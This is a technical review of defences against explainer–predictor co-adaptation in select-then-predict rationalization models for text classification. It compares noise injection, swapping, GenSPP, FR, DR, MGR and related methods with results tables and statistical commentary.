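Random selections can teach a predictor something useful about text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) applied EVAL-X to movie reviews with a BERT evaluator. They gave it the words of each review that were most typical of the label their classifier had predicted. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten tokens (words or parts of words) and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on the full review. They designed these selections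 to fool the evaluator, which raises doubts about EVAL-X as a test. But the selections could only fool the evaluator because it had learned from random selections which words go with which label.

Pretraining may explain the difference. BERT and RoBERTa first learn to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, which teaches them a good deal about word meanings and exposes them to text with gaps. Liu and colleagues probably used the small GRU network from their main experiments, which had pretrained word vectors but learned everything else from the beer reviews.

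The system also needs a working explainer. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) tried REAL-X on hospital discharge summaries, to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. Training failed at all five strengths they tried for the penalty on selected words, and they left REAL-X out of the text comparison. An evaluator trained on random selections from the same summaries did work, and it matched the original classifier on full texts, so the difficulty seems to lie in training the explainer.

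They suggest that REAL-X needed more tuning because of how it estimates gradients. It uses a refined form of REINFORCE, which scores each mask as a whole. In a long document, one score covers hundreds of choices, so it is hard to tell which words helped. REAL-X's results outside text were also mixed. In the same study, it scored highest of ten methods on heart recordings, narrowly ahead of the next, but second to last on retinal images.

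The two failures on text seem to have different causes. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the explainer was trained with the more stable Gumbel-softmax method, but the predictor had learned almost nothing. On the discharge summaries, a model could learn from random selections, but the explainer's training failed. Neither study paired a predictor pretrained on random selections of varying length with an explainer trained by Gumbel-softmax.

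## The case for separating or restructuring the training instead of adding noise

Noise injection, swapping and random selections all change which words the predictor receives during training. Several other groups change the training procedure itself, because they think interlocking comes from evaluating rationales with a predictor trained on the explainer's earlier selections. On this view, noise slows the overfitting but doesn't remove its cause. A replacement level of 0.1 leaves about 90% of a poor rationale intact, so the predictor can keep fitting to it, while a much higher level damages good rationales too.

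Ruggeri and Signorelli make this argument about systems that sample the mask at random. The mask may still change too slowly to stop the predictor from overfitting, and sampling adds variance and more settings to tune. They do not discuss noise injection, but the same points apply to it. They also object to partial separation, as in a 2022 system by Li and colleagues that trains both networks jointly, discards the explainer, and trains a new one against the frozen predictor. That predictor may already have overfitted during joint training.

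### A new predictor for every explainer

Ruggeri and Signorelli's own system, GenSPP, looks for the best-shaped rationales from which a newly trained predictor can do almost as well as one with the full text:

$$\min_\theta\;\Omega(m)\quad\text{such that}\quad\min_\omega\;\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_\omega(m\odot x),\,y\big)\le l+\epsilon.$$

Here $l$ is the loss of the best predictor on the full text and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Ordinary gradient training doesn't suit this problem, because evaluating any change to the explainer requires training another predictor. GenSPP instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, recombines the good ones and makes random changes:

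1. The program creates 50 explainers with random parameters.
2. It freezes each explainer and trains a new predictor on its rationales for three passes through the data.
3. It gives each explainer a fitness score based on its predictor's loss and the length and shape of its rationales.
4. It draws pairs of explainers, favouring those with high scores, and swaps their parameters beyond a randomly chosen point. It then adds a little random noise to the parameters of the resulting explainers.
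5. It trains and scores a new predictor for each of these.
6. It keeps the 25 best explainers, old or new, and draws another 25 at random, again favouring high scores. It then returns to step 4, for 100 generations in the main experiments.

The fitness score rises with

$$s=\sqrt{(1-\Omega)\,\big(1-\min(\mathcal{L}_{ce},1)\big)},$$

where $\Omega$ is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one explainer has perfect predictions but the worst possible penalty, and another scores 0.5 on both. Adding loss and penalty gives 1 in both cases. With the square root, the first explainer gets 0 and the second 0.5, so the search favours the balanced one. Explainers whose predictors exceed the loss limit are supposed to score badly. As printed, the formula gives them the highest fitness instead, which is presumably a misprint.

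No gradient passes from the predictor to the explainer, so the explainer can make yes-or-no choices without sampling. A predictor also never carries over what it learned from an earlier explainer. This removes interlocking as Yu and colleagues described it, because a good rationale is no longer scored by a predictor trained on a bad one.

### Results on strings and hate speech

Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on two data sets. The first has 10,000 random strings of 20 characters, each containing exactly one of the sequences "aba", "baa" and "abc", which determines its class. They added fragments of the other sequences so that a predictor would need all three characters to identify the class. The second, HateXplain, contains social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, marking the words that supported the label. Ruggeri and Signorelli merged the hateful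 and offensive classes and removed posts of more than 30 words.

They compared GenSPP with *FR*'s shared-layer system and three others. MGR trains several explainers with one predictor, MCD adds a predictor trained on the full text, and G-RAT uses a soft attention model as a guide. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The label score is the F1 for the predicted labels, averaged over the classes.

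| System | Strings: label score | Strings: rationale F1 | Posts: label score | Posts: rationale F1 | Posts: words selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 99.8 | 54.1 (4.0) | 72.1 | 31.2 (2.6) | 25.6% |
| MGR | 99.9 | 50.3 (11.2) | 71.1 | 29.4 (4.8) | 25.3% |
| MCD | 99.9 | 65.7 (3.8) | 70.4 | 27.9 (1.7) | 25.1% |
| G-RAT | 99.4 | 50.2 (7.8) | 73.9 | 36.2 (1.6) | 24.7% |
| GenSPP | 99.0 | 76.0 (0.6) | 69.7 | 42.6 (0.7) | 6.5% |

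GenSPP has the best rationales on both data sets and by far the smallest spread, though its label score is slightly lower. But on the posts, much of its lead comes from rationale length. Annotators marked about 12% of the words, while the rivals had a target of 22% and selected about 25%. When Ruggeri and Signorelli lowered that target to 10%, G-RAT selected 13% and its F1 rose to 40.4, 2.2 points below GenSPP. The other three then scored between 21 and 28, with standard deviations of 11 to 15 points. GenSPP's lead on the strings is more secure, because a lower target didn't help the rivals much there.

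They also repeated the test in which the explainer starts out selecting the first word to signal the label. On the posts, after ten passes of this misleading pretraining, FR's rationale F1 was only 7.2 and MGR's was 14.5. G-RAT did much better, at 34.3. GenSPP scored 39.9 after 100 generations and 42.8 after 150, but only one of its 50 initial explainers was skewed, whereas no rival had an unskewed explainer. A harder version filled GenSPP's initial population with noisy copies of the skewed explainer. Its label score after 100 generations barely changed, from 67.0 to 66.4.

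The search is slow because each run trains thousands of predictors. A run took about 36 minutes on the strings and 78 minutes on the posts, compared with 2.5 to 4.8 minutes for the competing methods. Evaluating explainers in parallel would shorten the runs, but these predictors were small, with only about 2,000 trainable parameters on the posts, a tiny fraction of BERT's. Ruggeri and Signorelli leave larger problems to future work. They also avoided the beer and hotel reviews because of overlap between the training and test data, small test sets and reliance on a single annotator, so there is no direct comparison of GenSPP with noise injection or swapping.

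### Codes that survive a fresh start

A new predictor can still learn a code. Suppose a frozen explainer signals the label by selecting either a full stop or a comma. The new predictor trains on thousands of these selections and their labels, so it will learn the rule quickly, probably faster than it would learn to interpret real praise. Its loss will be low and the rationale very short, so the explainer will get an excellent score. Training a new predictor therefore rules out only codes that take long joint training to learn.

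*FR*'s test with a skewed explainer supports this. The plain model's predictor started from random parameters, yet it reached high accuracy with an explainer that already signalled the label through the first word. The explainer kept training during the test, so the setup does not exactly match GenSPP, but the result suggests that an untrained predictor can easily learn a simple code.

GenSPP's objective may even favour codes. Jethani and colleagues proved that, if the text determines the label and the penalty grows with each selected word, the best explainer selects at most one word. GenSPP's penalty grows in this way, whereas its rivals use a target share of words. On the posts, GenSPP selected 0.75 words on average and learned to select none from the non-hateful ones. Ruggeri and Signorelli consider this flexibility useful, and an empty rationale is a sensible way to explain the absence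 of hate speech. However, any new predictor can also learn that an empty rationale means "not hateful", regardless of why the explainer left it empty.

The results on random strings are stronger evidence. GenSPP selected 2.29 characters on average, so it selected fewer than three in at least 23% of the strings, yet its label score was 99.0. If a predictor needs all three characters, as the design intended, some of the information must have come from the explainer's choice of characters or their positions. The rival models probably also passed information this way, because their labels were at least as accurate and their rationales overlapped less with the right sequences.

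GenSPP might still find real evidence because it is easier to find than a code. To use a code, an explainer has to work out the label from the whole post and then signal it. Selecting an insult only requires recognising the word, which a random search through a small network's parameters is more likely to discover. The rationale F1 of 42.6 on the posts suggests that this often happened. But this protection depends on codes being hard to find, and a better search or a larger explainer might weaken it. An evaluator trained on random selections, like the one Jethani and colleagues used, could check whether the explainer uses a code, but Ruggeri and Signorelli did not do this.

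### Importance scores instead of feedback

FRESH, the system whose masks Jacovi and Goldberg examined, separates the networks with less computation. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance. The words with the highest scores, or the stretch of text with the highest total, become the rationale. They then train a separate predictor only on these rationales. The system can use the scores directly or train an explainer to reproduce them.

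The scores need not explain the original classifier correctly, because the final label comes from a predictor that received only the selected words. Jain and colleagues report that this approach predicted better than jointly trained systems in automatic tests, and that people labeled texts more accurately when given only its rationales. The human test matters more for co-adaptation, because people are independent evaluators.

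Later results show that FRESH's performance depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a FRESH classifier using DeepLift scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 of a classifier with the full text. DeepLift, which traces a network's output back to its input words, and a scaled version of attention were the two best of the methods compared.

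Ruggeri and Signorelli object that FRESH relies on a rule of thumb to choose the words and that the explainer cannot learn from the predictor's results. Without this feedback, later training cannot recover good evidence that the scores missed. However, a code is less likely to develop because the first classifier is not trained to pass information to the second, though its scores can still reveal which label it favoured.

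### Keeping joint training but restraining the predictor

Other researchers keep the feedback and try to stop the predictor from fitting too quickly to bad rationales. *FR* reports that the predictor learns much faster than the explainer in the plain model, and that rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the explainer's. FR uses one encoder for both the explainer and the predictor, which removes the need to tune this ratio. The encoder also processes the full text when it serves the explainer, so it does not learn only from the current selections.

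This raised rationale F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 on beer appearance and from 47.1 to 57.1 on hotel location, but by only 1.5 points on beer palate. *FR* also gives a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any rationale made up only of uninformative words. If so, a full stop and a comma could not signal different labels. However, one step in the proof is doubtful. *FR* argues that adding an uninformative word leaves the prediction unchanged and therefore leaves the rest of the selection unchanged. Two different selections can lead to the same prediction, so the second claim does not follow.

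Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, keep separate encoders and slow the predictor directly. Their method, DR, rests on the Lipschitz constant, a measure of how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes. For a predictor $f$ and a distance $d$ between rationales, it is

$$L_c=\sup_{z\ne z'}\frac{|f(z)-f(z')|}{d(z,z')},$$

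the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of rationales. Now take a rationale $z_-$ from a negative text and $z_+$ from a positive one. If the predictor's probability of "positive" is wrong by $\varepsilon_-$ and $\varepsilon_+$ respectively, its two outputs differ by $1-\varepsilon_--\varepsilon_+$. The definition then gives

$$d(z_-,z_+)\ge\frac{1-\varepsilon_--\varepsilon_+}{L_c}.$$

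Suppose both errors are 0.1, so the numerator is 0.8. With a Lipschitz constant of 8, two rationales only 0.1 apart can produce these confident predictions, and a full stop and a comma might be far enough apart. With a constant of 0.4, the rationales must be at least 2 apart. On hotel reviews, human rationales from positive and negative texts were much further apart on average than random selections. A predictor with a small constant should therefore push the explainer toward words with clearly opposite meanings.

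The weak point is that distance measures difference rather than relevance. "Breakfast" and "elevator" may be far apart, yet they could serve as a code as easily as punctuation could. For this case, Liu and colleagues assume that rationales beyond a certain distance are probably informative.

DR multiplies the predictor's learning rate by the share of words selected, so if the explainer selects 15% of a review, the predictor learns at 0.15 times the explainer's rate. The loss can fall because the explainer finds more distinct rationales or because the predictor becomes more sensitive to small differences between them. Slowing the predictor makes the first cause more likely. DR raised rationale F1 from 73.2 to 84.5 on beer appearance and from 64.9 to 77.3 on aroma, with accuracy about two points higher on each. Limiting the predictor's sensitivity directly, by capping its Lipschitz constant,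 also improved the rationales but reduced accuracy.

DR's most striking result is with BERT, which usually makes a poor explainer. On beer appearance with BERT, the plain model scored 14.7, FR 29.8 and DR 85.0. DR also scored 87.2 with ELECTRA, another pretrained model. The paper doesn't report the spread of these scores across seeds, and BERT results vary a good deal between studies. If these scores hold up, changing one learning rate can solve much of the problem that Storek and colleagues added noise to address.

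### Several explainers for one predictor

A predictor that learns from a single explainer depends heavily on that explainer's starting point. In *MGR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore train three explainers from different random starts and average the predictor's loss over their rationales. After training, they keep only the first explainer. The three should agree by then, and averaging their scores instead made almost no difference.

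The reasoning is similar to that behind a majority vote. If each explainer has a 60% chance of starting with real evidence, a single explainer starts badly 40% of the time, but at least two out of three start badly only about 35% of the time. The risk keeps falling as the number of explainers grows. But if each has only a 40% chance of a good start, going from one explainer to three raises the risk from 60% to about 65%, so the method depends on explainers being more likely than not to start with real evidence.

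Liu and colleagues also give the three explainers different learning rates, $\eta$, $2\eta$ and $3\eta$, so that they don't become alike too soon. The predictor learns at $\eta/3$, which is three to nine times slower than the explainers. This is similar to what DR does with a single explainer, so it is hard to tell how much the extra explainers contribute. On beer palate, MGR scored 66.6 with separate rates and 57.2 when the explainers shared a single rate, which is below the 61.5 that the plain model scored in the DR study.

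The table compares these methods on Yu and colleagues' skewed-predictor test for beer palate. It shows the final rationale F1 by the number of passes the predictor first made on opening sentences alone.

| Skewed passes | Plain model | A2R | FR | DR | MGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 64.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
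| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 64.4 |

FR, DR and MGR all escape a trap that the plain model and A2R do not. The columns are not fully comparable, because the first two come from systems that selected whole sentences and the others from systems that selected words. The drop within each column is still informative, and it is small for DR and MGR. DR also did well when the explainer began with the first-word code, scoring 59.7 at the strongest skew, compared with 8.8 for the plain model. A predictor that learns slowly may give the explainer time to abandon a code before the predictor depends on it.

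These results count against the claim that only full separation works. But FR and MGR recovered poorly from a skewed explainer on the hate-speech posts, so their success on beer reviews doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Ruggeri and Signorelli did not include DR in that test.

MGR's extra explainers double the number of parameters in training. FR needs fewer parameters than the plain model, and DR adds none.

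### Changing what the networks learn from

Brinner and Zarrieß's system uses a single network, which reads the full text and outputs a label together with a soft mask for each class. The program then uses the mask for the correct class to create two altered texts, one that keeps the important words and one that fades them out. It passes both back through the same network. Training rewards the mask if the network can recover the label from the first text but not from the second.

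The network learns to classify only from unaltered texts. The altered texts change how it makes masks but don't teach it to label rationales, so it cannot learn to read labels encoded in the masks. REAL-X gets a similar benefit from random selections. The masks could still depend on quirks the classifier already has, and Brinner and Zarrieß try to limit this risk by favouring long, smooth stretches of text.

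Brinner and Zarrieß selected as many words as the annotators had marked and measured the overlap. On movie reviews, their method's F1 was 54.4, compared with 50.8 for a plain two-network system. The gap was wider on 954 biology abstracts, 41.6 to 27.0. Some of the gain probably comes from the smooth masks and from having a separate mask for each class, which matters for abstracts that belong to several classes. Brinner and Zarrieß also used human annotations to decide which version of each trained system to keep, so the test involved some human guidance.

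The drawback is that words outside the rationale can affect the label, because the label comes from the full text. The design therefore lacks the guarantee that makes select-then-predict models attractive, and its explanations need the same kind of checking as those of any ordinary classifier.

*Breaking Free from MMI* keeps that guarantee and changes the explainer's goal. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the usual aim of choosing the rationale that most reduces uncertainty about the label. In practice, this means minimising cross-entropy, which barely improves once the explainer has found part of the evidence. Liu and colleagues propose that the explainer should minimise

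$$-\log\big\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(z)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(z)$ is the list of numbers with which the predictor's encoder represents the rationale $z$, and the double bars denote its length as a vector, or norm. The predictor still minimises cross-entropy. The idea is that a network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones. To check this, they took human rationales from beer-aroma reviews and replaced some of the words with others from the same review. The improvement in cross-entropy slowed once about 60% of the words were genuine, but the norm rose faster as the rationale neared completion.

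They tested the norm alone and in combination with cross-entropy. The table shows average rationale F1 over five seeds.

| Data set | No defence | Noise injection | Norm | Norm and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 65.8 | 65.1 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 46.3 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

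The scores without any defense are identical to those in the swapping tests, so the results are comparable. The norm alone does about as well as swapping.

If the explainer is trained on the norm alone, its loss doesn't contain the label, so training doesn't directly reward it for encoding the label in its selections. But the explainer still learns from a predictor that was trained on those selections. If that predictor has learned to rely on full stops, selecting them may also produce a large norm. The new objective therefore addresses incomplete rationales better than it addresses co-adaptation.

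### What noise could add to these methods

Storek and colleagues' defence has a practical advantage over GenSPP and MGR because it adds no networks and takes little computing time. It compares less favourably with FR and DR, which add no networks either. DR also works without the word scores and vocabulary of substitutes that the defence needs.

Noise can be combined with most of these methods. FR, DR, MGR and the norm objective all pass a rationale from an explainer to a predictor, so a program can replace some of the words before they reach the predictor. Storek and colleagues added noise to A2R, which was itself a restructured form of joint training. FRESH could use noise while training its predictor, although its explainer would not learn from it. The single-network system is less suited to noise because its classifier trains on complete texts.

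It is uncertain whether the benefits of restructuring and noise add up. Brinner and Zarrieß ran A2R with and without noise, using Storek and colleagues' code. Noise raised rationale F1 from 48.6 to 49.2 on movie reviews and lowered it from 26.4 to 24.9 on the biology abstracts, where random selection scored 22.2. None of the studies of FR, DR, MGR or the norm objective combined the method with noise.

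Noise may help GenSPP most, since a new predictor can learn a simple code from a frozen explainer. Adding noise when that predictor is trained and evaluated would make a code based on one full stop unreliable and raise the predictor's loss. The loss would rise less for an explainer that selected several words of real evidence, so the search would be more likely to keep it. But GenSPP's bias toward very short rationales would work against this effect, and the noise would not disrupt codes based on the positions of the selected words.

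## What the noise does to accuracy and stability

In the original tests of both defences, accuracy rose more often than it fell, even though replacing or swapping selected words takes evidence away from the predictor during training. The table gives the average accuracy over five seeds, in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the first five rows, the two swapping figures come from Liu and colleagues and the rest come from tests by Storek and colleagues. The other six rows all come from Liu and colleagues.

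| Data set | No defence | Noise injection | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 82.1 (3.2) | 78.2 (1.9) | 82.1 (2.6) |
| MultiRC | 66.1 (1.9) | 66.4 (0.8) | 67.1 (2.3) |
| ERASER movie reviews | 84.0 (2.9) | 85.7 (2.7) | – |
| Larger film-review set, trained explainer | 82.4 (8.6) | 87.9 (1.8) | – |
| Larger film-review set, frozen explainer | 85.0 (0.8) | 85.8 (1.1) | – |
| Beer: appearance | 78.2 (3.3) | 80.8 (1.2) | 81.5 (2.5) |
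| Beer: aroma | 81.7 (2.4) | 82.1 (7.1) | 84.2 (2.1) |
| Beer: palate | 75.0 (3.5) | 82.4 (3.1) | 83.9 (2.1) |
| Hotel: location | 97.6 (0.4) | 97.3 (0.6) | 97.8 (0.3) |
| Hotel: service | 96.5 (1.5) | 96.9 (0.4) | 97.1 (1.0) |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 97.2 (1.6) | 96.7 (0.9) | 97.3 (0.4) |

Noise injection raised accuracy in eight of the 11 rows, and swapping never lowered it. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between seeds. Noise injection changed accuracy by more than three points in only three rows, lowering it on FEVER and raising it on beer palate and the larger film-review set.

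### How solid the largest changes are

On FEVER, noise injection lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. With five runs on each side, the standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.2^2}{5}+\frac{1.9^2}{5}}\approx 1.7.$$

The loss is about 2.3 times the standard error, just short of the roughly 2.4 that a conventional significance test requires with so few runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no change to a loss of about eight points. The size of the test set matters little here, because 3.9 points is about 240 of FEVER's 6,111 test examples. I would treat the loss as probably real but of uncertain size.

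The 5.5-point gain on the larger film-review set is bigger but has weaker support. Its standard error is 3.9 points because the undefended runs varied so much. A single bad run could explain that variation. If four of the undefended runs had reached 86.2% and the fifth only 67.0%, the average and standard deviation would match the published ones. Noise would then have added less than two points to an ordinary run and mainly prevented an occasional failure. Storek and colleagues don't report the individual runs. The 1.7-point gain on the ERASER movie reviews has even weaker support, since it amounts to only three or four of the 200 reviews in the test set.

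The gain on beer palate, 7.4 points with a standard error of 2.1, passes the test easily, but the undefended model did unusually badly there. Its accuracy was 75.0%, while *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports 82.6% to 87.1% for the plain model on the same aspect, depending on rationale length. In that paper's single-seed tests, noise injection changed accuracy on palate by −0.7, +1.3 and −3.0 points. Across all 12 of its comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, accuracy rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.4 points on appearance to gains of 3.2 on aroma.

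Even the same research group got different results for noise injection in two papers. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues report 78.2% accuracy on beer appearance, the same as the undefended model. The swapping study reports 80.8%. Both papers give the same replacement level (0.1), the same five seeds and the same accuracy for the undefended model. A gain of two or three points from noise injection is therefore too small to rely on.

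### Why accuracy can move either way

Noise can raise accuracy by regularising the predictor, making it harder for the predictor to memorise its training examples. In the ERASER movie data, the model trains on only 1,600 reviews and may go through them 20 times. Without noise, once the explainer's selections change little between passes, the predictor would receive nearly the same words from a review each time and could learn accidental details of them. With a replacement level of 0.2, about 20 words in a 100-word rationale change on every pass, so patterns that depend on one exact combination of words stop being useful, while general patterns, such as praise going with positive labels, remain.

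Accuracy can also rise because the explainer learns to select better evidence. The film-review results suggest that this effect matters more than regularisation. The predictor that gives the final label is a full BERT model whether the explainer's BERT weights are frozen or trained, so noise should regularise it about equally in both cases. But noise raised accuracy by only 0.8 points with the frozen explainer, compared with 5.5 with the trained one. This comparison is rough because the larger gain is uncertain.

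Noise can also lower accuracy by removing evidence. Suppose a claim says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the selected sentence says that it never opened. "Never" is a common word, so noise injection may well replace it. The predictor then has to learn the label "refuted" from a sentence that no longer refutes the claim. Select-then-predict models already have a similar problem, and noise adds to it by removing more information. Brinner and Zarrieß list lower accuracy than ordinary classifiers among these models' common problems and point out that masking might remove crucial information.

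But lost evidence doesn't explain the FEVER result very convincingly. The replacement level there was 0.05, so the noise replaced only about one selected word in 20. Swapping replaced about 30% of the selected words and had the same accuracy as the undefended model, although it was tested in a different system, with slightly more text selected (22.5% instead of 20%).

The training schedule could be partly responsible. On FEVER, Storek and colleagues trained for at most five passes through the data, stopping early after two without improvement. A predictor that receives slightly different text each time may learn more slowly and need more passes than this schedule allows.

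A third possibility is that the undefended model got some of its accuracy from a code between explainer and predictor. On FEVER, noise injection improved the overlap with human rationales while accuracy fell, as we would expect if the explainer had stopped signalling the label and started selecting evidence. The loss would then be a reason to distrust the original 82.1% accuracy rather than a fault of the defence. Storek and colleagues did not use an independent evaluator, which could check whether noise reduced the reliance on a code.

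### How much noise is too much

Storek and colleagues varied the replacement level and measured rationale F1 on the test sets, averaging over five seeds. The best level was 0.05 on FEVER, 0.1 on the ERASER movie reviews, 0.2 on the larger film-review set and 0.3 on MultiRC. On every data set, F1 fell when the level was too high, which they attribute to noise blocking the useful signal. Their main experiment on the ERASER reviews used 0.2, so they did not always use the level with the best test score. The curves show only rationale F1, not whether accuracy peaks at the same level.

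The damage grows quickly with the noise level when the predictor needs several words together. If each word has the same chance of being replaced, three particular words all survive 86% of the time at a level of 0.05, but only 34% of the time at 0.3. The method replaces common words more often, so distinctive words are more likely to survive than these figures suggest, and words like "never" are less likely to.

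Liu and colleagues tried swapping rates from 0 to 0.5 and explain the results by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the ratio of relevant to irrelevant text. A higher rate exposes the predictor to more words outside the explainer's current selection, but it also adds more words unrelated to the label to the rationale. If annotators marked a larger share of the text as relevant, more of the selected words are relevant before swapping, and a random replacement is more likely to be relevant too.

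This effect is easy to estimate. Let $P$ be the precision of the explainer's selection, $s$ the share of the text that it selects, $a$ the share that annotators marked and $p$ the swap rate. After swapping, the expected share of relevant words in the predictor's input is

$$(1-p)\,P+p\,\frac{a-sP}{1-s}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of relevant words among those the explainer left out. Putting in the undefended model's precision on each data set gives these rough figures:

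| Data set | Relevant words with no swapping | Swap rate 0.3 | Swap rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 75% | 55% | 42% |
| Beer: aroma | 67% | 49% | 37% |
| Beer: palate | 46% | 34% | 26% |
| Hotel: location | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| Hotel: service | 41% | 31% | 24% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 28% | 21% | 17% |

Liu and colleagues found that a rate of 0.5 was best for appearance and aroma, the two data sets with the most relevant text, and 0.3 was best for the hotel reviews, which fits their explanation. At 0.5, the predictor would receive about as little relevant text on hotel cleanliness as it did in the failed trial with random selections on beer appearance, where about 18% of the words were relevant. For palate, their main text gives 0.3 as the best rate, but their appendix gives 0.5.

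In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues mixed other words into human rationales for beer aroma. The predictor's accuracy and cross-entropy improved more slowly once over 60% of the words came from the rationales. This helps to explain why moderate swapping reduces accuracy so little. A swap rate of 0.3 leaves 70% of the explainer's selection in place, so if the selection is good, the predictor still receives most of the information it needs.

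The same reasoning does not explain the best noise levels. FEVER's best level was the lowest, though by that reasoning it should tolerate the most noise, because annotators marked a larger share of its text than they did in MultiRC or the ERASER movie reviews. MultiRC's explainer did no better than random selection without noise, so it may have tolerated more noise because it had less accuracy to lose. Storek and colleagues suggest that several features of the task and the training interact, but they leave the question open.

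### Stability from one seed to another

Papers on these defences use "stability" in at least three senses. It can mean that runs from different seeds end with similar results, that a single run proceeds smoothly, or that a prediction stays the same when some words change. A defence can improve one kind of stability and make another worse.

In the accuracy table, noise injection reduced the spread across seeds in four of the five rows from Storek and colleagues. The largest reduction, from 8.6 to 1.8, was on the film reviews with a trained explainer. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, noise injection reduced the spread on four of the six data sets but raised it from 2.4 to 7.1 on beer aroma. Swapping reduced the spread on all six.

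Standard deviations from five runs are very imprecise. With five runs on each side, one standard deviation must be about three times the other for the difference to be statistically significant on a conventional test. The increase on beer aroma falls just short of that ratio, and it did not recur in *Breaking Free from MMI*, which reports nearly the same average accuracy for noise injection on aroma, 82.2%, with a standard deviation of only 3.2. The reduction on the film reviews is significant, but the test is unreliable if one failed run caused most of the variation.

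Larger swings appear in the rationale scores. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, tested noise injection with three rationale lengths and five seeds. Their results for the beer reviews show how the standard deviation of rationale F1 changed when they added noise:

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.2 to 1.8 | 21.7 to 4.4 | 1.2 to 18.6 |
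| About 20% | 1.8 to 3.2 | 2.4 to 1.4 | 2.1 to 11.1 |
| About 30% | 1.9 to 0.5 | 5.4 to 3.0 | 7.0 to 12.4 |

Noise injection does not reliably make results more consistent across seeds. Across all 18 beer and hotel comparisons, the spread across seeds fell in eight, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. With the shortest rationales, noise made results on aroma much more consistent and raised the average F1 from 43.5 to 57.2, but it made results on palate less consistent and lowered the average from 52.4 to 23.1. Noise seems to help some runs succeed that would have failed and to cause others to fail that would have succeeded.

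A small spread can also mean that a model fails in the same way every time. On beer appearance with BERT, the undefended model's F1 had a standard deviation of only 1.7, compared with 7.9 for swapping. Swapping is still the better choice, because even a score two standard deviations below its average would be 31.4, above the undefended average of 25.2. The undefended figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, so the set-ups may differ. A spread as large as swapping's is not inevitable with BERT. The method in *Breaking Free from MMI*, which trains the explainer on the strength of the predictor's internal response, scored 49.9 on the same data with a standard deviation of 2.5.

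### Stability within a run

Storek and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that noise sometimes leads to "more unpredictable training runs". This seems to conflict with the lower spreads in most of their accuracy results. They don't say whether a run's progress becomes erratic or its final result becomes harder to predict.

If they mean erratic progress, the two observations are compatible. Because they kept the version of each run with the lowest validation loss, a run could swing widely from one pass to the next and still produce a good model. The person training the model would have to validate often and could not assume that the latest version is the best. Stopping early would also be riskier, since two bad passes in a row could end a run that was about to improve.

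The evidence on swapping concerns the predictor's smoothness during training. Liu and colleagues tracked an estimate of the predictor's Lipschitz constant, its maximum sensitivity to changes in the input. The estimate kept growing for a long time in the undefended model, but grew very slowly after about 70 passes with a swap rate of 0.5. They interpret the slower growth as less overfitting, since a predictor that has memorised trivial patterns tends to react abruptly to small changes.

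Their estimate is crude. For each training text, they calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in each selected word's vector, average those responses over the words, and measure the size of the average. They then keep the largest value in the training set, so one unusual text can determine the result. Strong responses to two words can also cancel out in the average. The estimate covers only tiny changes, whereas replacing one word with another changes the vector a lot.

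### Stability when the words change

Storek and colleagues say noise injection is meant to enforce "prediction stability", and this third sense is the closest to what the method trains. The predictor has to give the same label when random words replace some of the selected ones. The published tests of noise injection and swapping don't measure how well the finished models do this.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) ran a related test on select-then-predict models that used neither defence. They inserted distracting text that left the correct label unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. The tests covered five data sets for review classification, fact-checking and question answering. Under the strongest attack, the select-then-predict models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while classifiers that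 read the full text lost between 11% and 27%. When the explainer leaves out the inserted sentence, that sentence cannot affect the predictor.

This protection varied with the wording of the inserted sentence and its position in the text. Training on human rationales did not make it more reliable, and models trained on them lost four to ten points more than models that were not. The protection depended most on whether the explainer left out the distracting text. Chen and colleagues improved robustness by up to 4.9% by adding artificial rationales to the explainer's training.

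Noise injection may not help much with that part of the problem, because it alters the words after the explainer has made its selection. The explainer always receives clean text during training, so it is never trained to ignore an inserted sentence. The predictor is trained on text with stray words, so it might cope better if part of the inserted sentence ended up in the rationale. One of the attacks in the 2022 study inserts random words from the vocabulary, which closely resembles the training noise, so it would be a good test for a benefit. Swapping prepares the predictor less directly, since its replacement words always come from the same text.

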